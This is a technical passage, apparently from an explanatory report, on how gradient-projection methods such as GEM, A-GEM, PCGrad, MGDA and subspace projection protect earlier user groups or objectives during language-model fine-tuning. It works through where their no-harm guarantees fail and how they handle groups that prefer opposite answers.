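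With several protected groups, GEM handles all the constraints together, whereas PCGrad projects off one gradient at a time. Suppose that GEM must also protect a group C with gradient $(1, -1)$. The update $(0, 1)$ would raise C's loss by $\eta$. Projecting it off C's gradient gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which harms neither A nor C but raises the loss of B, the group in training, by $\eta$. GEM instead returns the zero vector, because no small step here helps B without harming A or C. The solution of the quadratic program always satisfies $\langle g, d\rangle = \lVert d\rVert^2$, so GEM never raises the new group's loss to first order, but it can stop that group's training.

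### The original experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM in 2017 on small image networks, with tasks in place of groups of users. Each network learned 20 tasks in sequence. In one test, each task used handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After a single pass through the data, an unprotected network averaged 53 per cent accuracy over all the tasks, while a network trained with GEM averaged 86 per cent. The same network trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached 83 per cent.

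Longer training on each task increased the difference. With five passes over each task's data, the unprotected network ended at 43 per cent, and its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 40 points since it learned them. GEM ended at 89 per cent, with an average fall of 2 points.

On CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each, GEM raised final accuracy from 46 to 68 per cent, but it needed a fairly large memory. In a comparison of memory sizes, accuracy rose from 49 per cent with 10 stored pictures per task to 65 per cent with 256, about a tenth of each task's training data.

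### One constraint for all earlier groups

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by replacing GEM's separate constraints with a single one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes its gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. If the new gradient conflicts with $g_{\text{ref}}$, A-GEM removes the new gradient's component along $g_{\text{ref}}$, using the same formula as PCGrad. This needs one extra backward pass and no quadratic program, however many groups came before. With only one earlier group, A-GEM and GEM apply the same rule.

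Chaudhry and colleagues found almost no difference in average accuracy between GEM and A-GEM. On digits with scrambled pixels, GEM reached 89.5 per cent and A-GEM 89.1, against 47.9 for an unprotected network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 61.2, 62.3 and 42.9. By their reported training times, A-GEM was about 7 times faster on the digits and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100, although they describe it as about 100 times faster. A-GEM is faster partly because it makes fewer corrections. As tasks accumulated, GEM corrected nearly every step, while A-GEM's corrections levelled off at a much lower rate.

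A-GEM protects each group less reliably than GEM, because the average loss on stored examples can stay level while one group's loss rises. On the stored CIFAR-100 images, accuracy on the worst-affected task fell 5 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. On new images from the same tasks, the largest drops were 14 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM, so GEM protected the stored examples much better than the tasks they came from.

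### Requiring more than a level loss

One remedy is to require the loss on the stored examples to fall. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, explain why this can help. With high probability, the inner product on all of a group's data is at least the inner product on its stored examples minus an error $\Delta$, which shrinks as the memory grows. After a correction, GEM typically leaves the stored inner product at exactly zero, so the update can still harm the group even when $\Delta$ is small. Requiring the stored inner product to be positive leaves room for this error.

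GEM already had a setting of this kind, called memory strength. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe it as a small constant added to each $v_k$, and 0.5 worked best on all three of their datasets. According to Liu, Ye and colleagues, the implementation instead uses the constant as a minimum for each $v_k$. They say the constant raised average accuracy by 1.55 to 1.85 points on two benchmarks of digit images.

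In the running example, $v$ is already 3, so a floor of 0.5 changes nothing and the update stays at $(0, 1)$. Adding 0.5 instead changes the update to $(0.5, 1)$, which lowers A's loss by $0.5\eta$ but raises B's by the same amount, even though the model is training on B's own data.

A floor matters most when the gradients do not conflict. If B's gradient were $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to A's, plain GEM would leave it unchanged, but a floor of 0.5 would turn it into $(0.5, 1)$ and lower A's loss by $0.5\eta$. In effect, the floor mixes some training on the stored examples into every step, so it can counteract slow drift, which plain GEM does not correct until the inner product turns negative.

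Liu, Ye and colleagues also propose splitting each constraint into several. Their modular GEM applies GEM separately to blocks of the network's parameters, or to portions of a task's stored examples. A group's loss then must not rise, to first order, in any part, so gains in one part cannot offset harm in another. Splitting the parameters needs no extra backward passes, but splitting the examples multiplies the time to compute gradients by the number of portions.

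Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, add a margin to A-GEM. They first scale both gradients to length 1, written $\hat g$ and $\hat g_{\text{ref}}$, and require $\langle \hat g_{\text{ref}}, d\rangle \ge \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. When $\hat g$ falls short of the margin, the update is

$$d = \hat g + \bigl(\epsilon - \langle \hat g, \hat g_{\text{ref}}\rangle\bigr)\,\hat g_{\text{ref}} .$$

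The word "soft" is misleading, because any positive $\epsilon$ makes the rule stricter than A-GEM's. The update in the running example is about $(\epsilon, 0.32)$, which helps B only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.11. Hu, Zhang and colleagues got their best results with $\epsilon$ at about 0.07 on scrambled digits and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. A value of 0.5 would raise B's loss in the example, so a margin tuned for average accuracy on one set of tasks could be far too large for groups that disagree strongly.

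They also tried a simpler method that skips projection and averages the two gradients after scaling them to the same length, so that a small step cannot harm either group. In their tests, this average did better than A-GEM but not as well as the version with a tuned margin.

### Projecting off a stored subspace

Another family of methods prevents the model's parameters from moving in certain directions. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) reviews, stores gradients of the network's outputs on earlier examples. During later training, it removes from each new gradient the component that lies in the span of the stored gradients, which is the set of all their linear combinations. This keeps the network's outputs on the earlier examples fixed to first order. Storage is difficult because each stored gradient is as large as the model.

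*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) uses a more compact summary. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient for one example is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above. Every update to $W$ is therefore built from the layer's inputs.

After each task, Saha, Garg and Roy run a sample of the task's data through the network and collect the inputs to each layer. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data they account for, gives a small set of important directions. These become the columns of a matrix $M$. During later training, each layer's gradient $g_W$ changes to

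$$g_W \leftarrow g_W - g_W M M^\top .$$

An update of this form does not change the layer's output for any input in the span of $M$. Unlike GEM's constraint, this holds for steps of any size, which Saha and colleagues give as a reason their method can use higher learning rates than OGD. The method also stores no raw examples, which helps if users do not want a company to keep their data.

Subspace projection prevents later training from changing the loss of a group served first along the protected directions, even for the better, whereas GEM only prevents that loss from rising. The methods therefore differ when the groups' gradients agree. The table compares the original example with one in which B's gradient is $(3, 1)$, using $g_A$ as the protected direction for subspace projection.

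| Rule | Change in A's and B's loss, $g_B = (-3, 1)$ | Change in A's and B's loss, $g_B = (3, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | +3η and −10η | −3η and −10η |
| GEM | 0 and −η | −3η and −10η |
| Subspace projection | 0 and −η | 0 and −η |

GEM and subspace projection give the same update when the groups conflict. When the groups agree, GEM keeps the whole benefit for both, while subspace projection loses all of A's gain and nine tenths of B's. A method that stores only layer inputs cannot avoid this loss, because the inputs do not show which way along a direction would help the earlier group.

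According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs for different tasks overlap substantially, so more recent work relaxes the constraint. This limitation is serious for user groups because people who speak the same language ask many of the same questions. Protecting all the directions that one group's prompts use could therefore leave little room to learn another group's preferences.

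### Subspace projection in language models

Researchers have applied subspace projection to language models mainly in safety training, where the "groups" are training objectives, with general capability served first and refusal of harmful requests second. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts the layer-input approach to reinforcement learning. The method records the original model's internal representations on a general dataset and projects each safety gradient onto the directions those representations do not use.

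*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to define the subspace. Its method, OGPSA, computes one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful answers, then removes from every safety gradient the component that lies in the span of these two. Because the two gradients change as the model changes, OGPSA recomputes them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen responses.

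The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. The safety data consisted of 10,000 examples in which the preferred response was a refusal. The last column shows results from training without projection on the safety data plus 10,000 general preference pairs. Higher scores are better on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO with OGPSA | DPO with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
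| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 57.3 |
| Refusing toxic requests (WildChat) | 15.8 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Helpful, honest, harmless (HHH) | 86.6 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 2.59 |

Ordinary DPO lowered the model's instruction-following score by 26 points, while OGPSA lowered it by less than 4. But OGPSA improved jailbreak resistance by only about 29 points, compared with 41 for ordinary DPO. Mixing general data into the training preserved the model's abilities about as well as OGPSA did, but produced almost no gain on the two safety benchmarks.

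On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary DPO did much less damage, lowering the instruction score by only about 1 point. OGPSA raised jailbreak resistance on this model from 63.6 to 72.6. The first-order rule cannot explain this gain, because at equal step size projection can only slow progress on the safety loss. Projection may have acted as a regulariser, as Yu and colleagues suspected PCGrad did.

Sun and colleagues report that when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, OGPSA raised the average gain over the original Llama model from 19.7 per cent with ordinary training to 33.0 per cent. This headline result is weaker than it looks because it averages relative changes over ten benchmarks, which gives the tiny SimpleQA scores a very large influence. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training has the higher average gain, at 31.4 per cent compared with 28.6 per cent for OGPSA. The individual scores are a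 better guide, and they show a trade-off between safety and capability.

In tests of OGPSA on Qwen, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.57 without protection, 1.94 when only the helpfulness direction was protected, and 3.17 when only the truthfulness direction was protected. If the same pattern holds for users, a group that supplies no reference examples may get little protection. With both directions protected, the score was 3.35 when OGPSA recomputed the gradients every 5 steps, but only 1.50 when it never recomputed them.

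OGPSA added about an hour to a supervised training run that otherwise took 1 hour 49 minutes. Mixing in general data added more than two hours.

### Memory, adapters and I-GEM

A thousand stored preference pairs with 1,000 tokens each would need only about 4 megabytes. The gradients are far larger because each contains one number for every trainable parameter, and GEM needs all the earlier groups' gradients at once to form its update. The following estimates assume 2 bytes per number and use the 8-billion-parameter model and 84-million-parameter LoRA adapter from the first section.

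| Gradients held in memory | Full model | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier group | 16 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Ten earlier groups, GEM | 160 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Ten earlier groups, A-GEM | 16 GB | 0.17 GB |

At 4 bytes per number, all the figures double. The new group's gradient, the model and the optimiser state take additional memory. For full fine-tuning, GEM with ten groups would need several large processors just to hold the gradients, but with an adapter the extra memory is small. An adapter reduces computing time less than it reduces memory, since each backward pass still runs through the whole model.

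Applying GEM only to the adapter does not weaken its first-order protection, because the rest of the model does not change. Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026) show in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* that constraints on the adapter's gradients are equivalent, to first order, to constraints on the full model.

They also replace the exact solver, which in the original GEM ran on the computer's main processor, with a short approximation that runs on the graphics processor. Their method, I-GEM, repeats the step

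$$v \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ v - s\,(GG^\top v + Gg)\bigr)$$

a few times, where $s$ is a step size. It starts from the $v$ it found for the previous batch. Stopping early means that the update may still conflict slightly with an earlier group.

Tekmen and colleagues tested I-GEM on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, a small model by current standards. The model sorted news stories from the AG News dataset into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The "groups" were three tasks with different proportions of these categories. I-GEM used three repetitions per update. Each result is an average over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

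| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Time per projection (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 77.45 ± 3.26 | 10.4 ± 3.7 | 1.96 |
| A-GEM | 76.01 ± 1.79 | 10.3 ± 3.7 | 0.0002 |
| I-GEM | 77.41 ± 3.25 | 11.1 ± 1.9 | 0.002 |

I-GEM matched GEM's accuracy and made the projection about 900 times faster. With three tasks, the dual problem has at most two unknowns, so much of GEM's time probably went into the external solver and moving data to it. I-GEM was 1.4 points more accurate than A-GEM, which is less than the spread between runs, although Tekmen and colleagues call I-GEM "decisively more accurate."

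Performance on earlier tasks fell 10 to 11 points with all three methods. The experiment had no unprotected model for comparison, so it cannot show how much forgetting each method prevented. It also tested classification rather than preference training, and all three tasks used the same labels, so no two tasks required different answers to the same news story.

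## What does the promise of no harm cover, and where does it fail?

An update from GEM, MGDA or two-group PCGrad should not raise a protected group's loss, assuming that steps are small, the sampled data represent the group, and the optimiser applies the update as computed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato say only that an update that passes GEM's test is "unlikely to increase the loss at previous tasks" if the loss is nearly linear over one step and the stored examples are representative. When an assumption fails, a group's loss can rise even though every update satisfies its constraint.

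### Finite steps and old gradients

The first-order rule leaves out curvature. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$L_j(\theta - \eta d) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_j, d\rangle + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, d^\top H_j\, d ,$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of group $j$'s loss. After GEM corrects a conflict, $\langle g_j, d\rangle$ is usually exactly zero, so only the curvature term remains. If the loss curves upwards along $d$, it rises however short the step is.

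In the running example, A's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and GEM's update is $(0, 1)$. With a second derivative of 20 along the update and $\eta = 0.1$, A's loss rises by 0.1. Shorter steps reduce this harm but don't remove it. A step a tenth as long raises the loss by 0.001, and covering the same distance takes ten such steps, so the total rise is about 0.01.

MGDA has more room for error, because its update satisfies $\langle g_j, d\rangle \ge \lVert d\rVert^2$ for every group. If $M$ is the largest rate at which any group's gradient can change, then

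$$L_j(\theta - \eta d) \le L_j(\theta) - \eta\Bigl(1 - \frac{M\eta}{2}\Bigr)\lVert d\rVert^2 ,$$

so every group's loss falls for any step size below $2/M$. Hoang and colleagues prove convergence under the same limit for their block-by-block version of MGDA. The result requires exact gradients and plain gradient steps, and $M$ is hard to estimate for a language model.

Reusing a protected gradient for several steps saves time but adds another error. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, construct an example in which the protected loss is half the squared distance from a minimum. Every update is perpendicular to the gradient, so it passes GEM's test, but it still moves away from the minimum. If the developer recomputes the gradient before each step and each step is a fifth as long as the current distance, the loss grows by 4 per cent per step, or 37 per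 cent over eight steps. If the developer computes the gradient once and takes eight steps in the same direction, each a fifth as long as the starting distance, the loss ends at 3.56 times its starting value.

### Unrepresentative data

GEM stores the most recent examples, so its memory may cover only part of a group if the data arrive sorted, for example by region.

Suppose half of group A's users have the gradient $(1, 1)$ and the other half $(1, -1)$, so the whole group's gradient is $(1, 0)$, but the memory contains examples from only the first half. If B's gradient is $(-3, 1)$, GEM returns $(-2, 2)$, which leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged. But the other half's loss rises by $4\eta$, and the whole group's by $2\eta$. A representative memory would give the update $(0, 1)$, which leaves the group's average loss unchanged but still raises the second half's loss by $\eta$,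 because the constraint protects only the average over whatever the developer has defined as a group.

Random noise also weakens the protection. Suppose the noise in a batch gradient is $k$ times as long as the true gradient. In a space with millions of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to both the true gradient and the new group's gradient. Projecting the new gradient off the noisy one then removes only a share $1/(1+k^2)$ of the harm, which is half when $k=1$ and a tenth when $k=3$. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient directions in language model fine-tuning as particularly noisy, so the loss of protection could be large. Storing more examples in memory helps, but slowly. In the bound by Liu, Ye and colleagues, part of the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stored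 examples, so halving that part takes four times as many.

Ma and colleagues measured how much these errors matter in practice. They trained an adapter on Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of texts with codes, then tested whether the model could still answer questions it had answered correctly before, mostly about following a required format. In place of two groups of users, they had an old task and a new one. After each optimiser step, they projected the actual change in the parameters so that, to first order, it would not raise the loss on the old task.

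In runs that used 12 stored examples and recomputed their gradient at every step, the constrained term lowered the old loss by 0.52 in total. The mismatch between the stored and test examples raised it by 0.46, and finite steps and numerical error together added another 0.33, for a net rise of 0.27. All 8,192 projected updates across all settings and two models satisfied the constraint, yet Mistral kept only about 4 per cent of its old answers, compared with 3 per cent without protection. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept almost all its old answers even without protection, so it was a much easier test.

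### Harm hidden by A-GEM's average

A-GEM checks only an average over the protected groups, so it can allow an update that helps one group and harms another. Suppose two protected groups have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the new group's gradient is $(-1, 2)$. The average protected gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its inner product with the new gradient is 0.5. Because this is positive, A-GEM makes no correction. The first group's loss rises by $\eta$ and the second's falls by $2\eta$.

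GEM would return $(0, 2)$, which leaves the first group's loss unchanged and reduces the new group's gain only from $5\eta$ to $4\eta$. But GEM can also block a step that would lower the average loss, which is why Chaudhry and colleagues expect A-GEM to do better on average.

A small group is at even greater risk if each group's share of the memory is proportional to the data it supplied. If the first group makes up a tenth of the memory, the average gradient is $(0.1, 0.9)$. A new gradient of $(-17, 2)$ then passes the test, although it raises the small group's loss by $17\eta$ and lowers the large group's by only $2\eta$. Giving each group an equal share of the memory reduces this risk, but only separate constraints prevent one group's gain from offsetting another's loss.

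### PCGrad with three groups

PCGrad's guarantee for two groups does not extend to three. It fails, for example, when the gradients of groups 1, 2 and 3 have length 1, point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees respectively, and are each projected off the others in numerical order. Projecting group 1's gradient off group 2's gives $(0.75, 0.433)$. Projecting that result off group 3's gradient gives $(0.375, -0.217)$, which conflicts with group 2's gradient again.

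| Group | Original gradient | After both projections | Change in loss from the summed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.375, −0.217) | +0.375η |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.375, 0.217) | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | (−0.375, −0.217) | −0.375η |

The original gradients add up to zero, so the model is already at a Pareto stationary point, and ordinary training would leave it there. PCGrad's summed update is $(-0.375, -0.217)$, which moves the model and raises group 1's loss.

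Random order evens out the harm over many steps but does not prevent it at individual steps. Each of the three groups' gradients can be projected in two orders, which makes eight combinations. The update is zero in two of them, and one group's loss rises by $0.375\eta$ in the other six. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that PCGrad's reliance on random order is a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

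*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) confirms that PCGrad's update is guaranteed to avoid conflict only with one or two objectives. The paper's alternative, UPGrad, avoids conflict with any number of objectives. It replaces each group's gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with no group, then averages the results. Finding each vector means solving GEM's quadratic program with every group protected. In the example, UPGrad's update is zero. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves that projecting any weighted average of the gradients in the same way leads to Pareto stationarity, given smooth losses and a suitable step size.

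### What Adam does to a projected gradient

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients, $m$, and of their squares, $v$, and moves the parameter by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Yu and colleagues pass PCGrad's update to Adam in place of the ordinary gradient, and Tekmen and colleagues do the same with I-GEM and AdamW. The constraint therefore applies to the gradient that Adam receives, not to the update that Adam makes to the model.

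Suppose the protected gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the new gradient is $(-4, 2)$. Their inner product is −10, so GEM changes the new gradient to $(-1, 3)$, which is perpendicular to the protected one. On Adam's first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is each gradient component divided by its absolute value, which gives $(-1, 1)$. Adam subtracts $\eta(-1, 1)$ from the parameters, and the protected loss rises by $2\eta$ to first order. The uncorrected gradient $(-4, 2)$ would have produced the same step, so the projection has no effect here.

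The running average $m$ can also break the constraint, because it includes gradients that satisfied the constraints of earlier steps but may violate the current one. Keeping the subspace of allowed directions fixed avoids this problem, as *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out, because an average of gradients inside the subspace stays inside it. Rescaling can still push the step outside it. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, regardless of the constraint.

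One fix is to project Adam's step. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, trained agents on a sequence of games. They saw catastrophic forgetting when they passed projected gradients to Adam, but got strong results when they projected Adam's step instead.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, studied methods that remove only a share $\alpha$ of the gradient in protected directions. The smaller gradient also makes $v$ smaller, which enlarges Adam's steps in those directions by a factor of about $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this factor of two cancels the intended halving. They propose a different repair, which uses the projected gradient for $m$ but the original gradient for $v$.

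The test of the repair used a language model with 256 million parameters that learned eight text domains in turn, so the "groups" were domains. The forgetting score, where lower is better, was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the repair. When the domains overlapped more, the repair with a fixed $\alpha$ scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 without protection. It worked only when $\alpha$ shrank as the overlap grew, which lowered the score to 9.4.

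Ma and colleagues directly compared projection before Adam with projection after it, again on Mistral. They used either one constraint on the average old loss or a separate constraint for each category of old question. The table shows the percentage of old answers that the model still gave. The last column comes from two further sets of 60 questions each, on which the whole response had to match and end correctly.

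| Protection | Original questions | Further questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Average constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 |
| Average constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| Training on some old examples | 97.8 | 74.0 |

Projection after Adam makes the actual step satisfy the constraint, yet it preserved far fewer answers than projection before Adam. This is probably because a correction made before Adam becomes part of Adam's running averages and keeps lowering the loss on the old task. In related runs, I-GEM, which acts before Adam, kept that loss on average 0.34 below its starting level during training, while projection after Adam left it about 0.29 above. The success of projection before Adam may therefore come more from continued training on the old task than from the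 constraint.

### The scale of a LoRA adapter

Doubling $U$ and halving $V$ in a LoRA adapter leaves the product $UV$ unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. But the derivatives with respect to $U$ halve and those with respect to $V$ double, which can change whether two gradients conflict.

Suppose only two adapter parameters have non-zero gradients, one in $U$ and one in $V$. A's gradient is $(1, 1)$ and B's is $(2, -1)$. Their inner product is 1, so GEM would leave B's gradient unchanged, and a step along it would lower A's loss by $\eta$ and B's by $5\eta$. After the rescaling, the gradients are $(0.5, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and their inner product is −3.5. An uncorrected step along B's gradient would now raise A's loss by $3.5\eta$. GEM's correction prevents this but reduces B's gain from $5\eta$ to about $2.1\eta$.

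Both calculations are correct to first order, because the same step in the adapter's parameters changes the full weights differently at each scale. Rescaling therefore preserves GEM's guarantee but changes which updates GEM corrects and how much the new group loses. The measured conflict between two groups also depends partly on the choice of adapter scale.

Tekmen and colleagues show how to measure distance by the change in the full weights rather than in the adapter's parameters. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the full weights with respect to those parameters, the squared length of an adapter step $u$ becomes $u^\top J^\top J u$. To save computation, they leave this correction out of I-GEM and project the raw adapter gradients.

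### Lower loss, worse answers

DPO's loss depends on the margin between two responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and the rejected one by 5. The margin grows by 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.55. But the model is now about seven times less likely to give the preferred response. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which the group may like even less.

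Individual answers can also change while the average loss stays stable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one different token early on can alter the rest of the response. Ma and colleagues show that a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will give identical answers if, at every position, every token's score changes by less than half the chosen token's lead over the runner-up. A constraint on the average loss does not enforce this limit.

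These experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. With 48 stored examples and a fresh gradient at every step, the loss on the old task hardly changed on a small test set (it fell by 0.02), but the model still gave only one of its 23 old answers. Unrepresentative data was again part of the problem, since the loss on a wider test set rose by 0.32. Users would also notice the failures. Without protection, 886 of 960 responses to the further questions contained the new task's code labels.

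The measured harm also depends on what counts as a good answer. In another experiment, developers trained a model to extract structured information from text and kept training it on old examples to guard against harm. On one set of old questions, 99.6 per cent of the model's responses still had the right content, but only 82.1 per cent had exactly the required form.

### Harm compared with the starting model

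If no single step raised a group's loss, the group could not end up worse than it began. This is why Lopez-Paz and Ranzato could drop the comparison with an earlier model. But each test compares against the current loss, so GEM does not require training to reverse earlier rises. An average rise of 0.0001 per step, too small to see in noisy training data, adds 0.2 over 2,000 steps. That would undo most of the progress of a group whose DPO loss had fallen from 0.69 to 0.45.

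Ma and colleagues prove a limit on the total. If the constraint holds exactly, the stored examples fully represent the group, and the developer recomputes their gradient every $r$ steps, then

$$L_j(\theta_T) - L_j(\theta_0) \le \frac{M r}{2}\sum_{t<T} \lVert u_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $u_t$ is the actual change in the parameters at step $t$. The limit grows with the length of training, and the example of the tangent steps reaches it exactly.

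Convergence to a Pareto stationary point does not protect against this kind of harm. If a developer trains only on group B until the gradient of B's loss is zero, the model is Pareto stationary whatever group A's loss is, because no small step can lower B's loss further. Chen and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for their preference-training method, so their guarantee does not show that every objective ends up better than it started.

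### Reducing the risk

Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves the limit on total harm, and recomputing the gradient at every step instead of every eighth divides it by eight. On Mistral, recomputing the gradient immediately before a step reduced the harm from that step. But over whole runs with 12 stored examples, the model kept 3.8 per cent of its old answers whether Ma and colleagues recomputed the gradient every step or every eighth. Recomputing the gradient more often cannot make up for stored examples that poorly represent what the developer wants to protect.

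A margin can cover sampling error and curvature together. Suppose the developer requires $\langle \hat g_j, d\rangle \ge m$, where $\hat g_j$ is the gradient on the stored examples and $\Delta$ is the sampling error. The group's true loss will not rise in a plain gradient step if

$$m \ \ge\ \Delta + \frac{M\eta}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

In practice a developer would have to guess $\Delta$ and $M$, and the condition does not apply after Adam has rescaled the update.

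Testing each group on held-out data avoids these assumptions because it measures the trained model directly. Ma and colleagues trained Mistral to classify news, then to classify sentiment, then to extract information. They compared GEM with CLoRA and OPLoRA, which restrict where the adapter can move, and with continued training on old examples. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over only two runs.

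| Protection | News | Sentiment | Average of all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| GEM | 68.8 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| CLoRA | 50.0 | 91.4 | 80.5 |
| OPLoRA | 74.2 | 70.3 | 81.3 |
| Training on some old examples | 81.3 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

GEM, CLoRA and OPLoRA all raised average accuracy, but each left one of the earlier tasks less accurate than fine-tuning without protection did. OPLoRA satisfied its constraint almost perfectly, but the constraint protected directions that were important in the original model, not what the model had since learned about news and sentiment.

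The tests also need to run during training if the developer might release an intermediate version. Projection before Adam, with one average constraint, left 97.8 per cent of the original answers intact at the end of training, but only 29.9 per cent after 16 of the 128 steps. For preference data, a useful test would ask members of each group whether they prefer the model's answers from before or after fine-tuning. Even small groups need enough comparisons. With 200 independent votes, a preference rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could easily miss a smaller decline.

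## What happens when two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt?

Smaller steps and better data reduce the failures described so far, but they don't help when two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, any change that suits one group makes the model worse for the other, and the methods differ in which group's preference they favor.

### One pair with two labels

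Suppose groups A and B compare the same two responses to a prompt, and A prefers $y_1$ while B prefers $y_2$. Write

$$m = \beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)\,], \qquad p = \sigma(m).$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin from A's side, and $p$ is the modelled preference probability, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ according to the model. A's loss is $-\log p$ and B's is $-\log(1-p)$. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO then gives

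$$g_A = -(1-p)\,\nabla m, \qquad g_B = p\,\nabla m .$$

Both gradients are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so the cosine between them is −1 for any model. Training can change only their lengths. When $p$ is 0.9, B's gradient is nine times as long as A's.

When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, the gradients of their losses are opposite only in direction. The sum of the losses has a minimum of $2\log 2$, about 1.39, at $p = 0.5$, so joint training can aim for a compromise. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly describes the two losses as negatives of each other.

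### What each method does with the pair

With PCGrad, both projected gradients are zero, so the model's weights do not change. Yu and colleagues rely on batch noise to avoid this outcome, but it cannot prevent it when both groups' batches contain only this pair.

MGDA also stops, because some weighted average of the two gradients is zero. The formula for A's weight gives $\alpha = p$, so MGDA always picks the weights under which the current model is already optimal.

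Under GEM, the result depends on which group the model trained on first, because GEM removes all of the later group's gradient and the model keeps its current preference. One-sided projection in joint training favours the protected group even more. If A is protected, the projection removes B's gradient but keeps A's, so the model learns A's answer as if B's data were absent.

A weighted sum does move the model. With weights that add up to 1, its gradient is

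$$w_A\,g_A + w_B\,g_B = (p - w_A)\,\nabla m ,$$

so training raises $p$ when it is below $w_A$, lowers it when it is above, and stops when the two are equal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the margin settles at $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If $p$ started at 0.5, A's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.36 and B's has risen from 0.69 to 1.20.

CAGrad reaches the same point more slowly. The best update for the worse-off group would be zero, but CAGrad limits how far the update can be from the ordinary gradient $g_0$, so the result is $(1-c)\,g_0$. The version by Liu and colleagues weights the groups equally and ends at $p = 0.5$. Chen and colleagues let the developer choose the weights, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 their version ends at $p = 0.7$.

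| Method | Final $p$ if it starts at 0.5 | Final $p$ if it starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MGDA | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GEM, training on B and protecting A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| CAGrad, same weights | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A modest majority in the data can lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time, if training runs long enough to reach the minimum. A preference probability of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin means that training has multiplied the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by about 4,800. If the reference model gave the two responses equally often, the trained model would give A's almost every time, rather than 70 per cent of the time.

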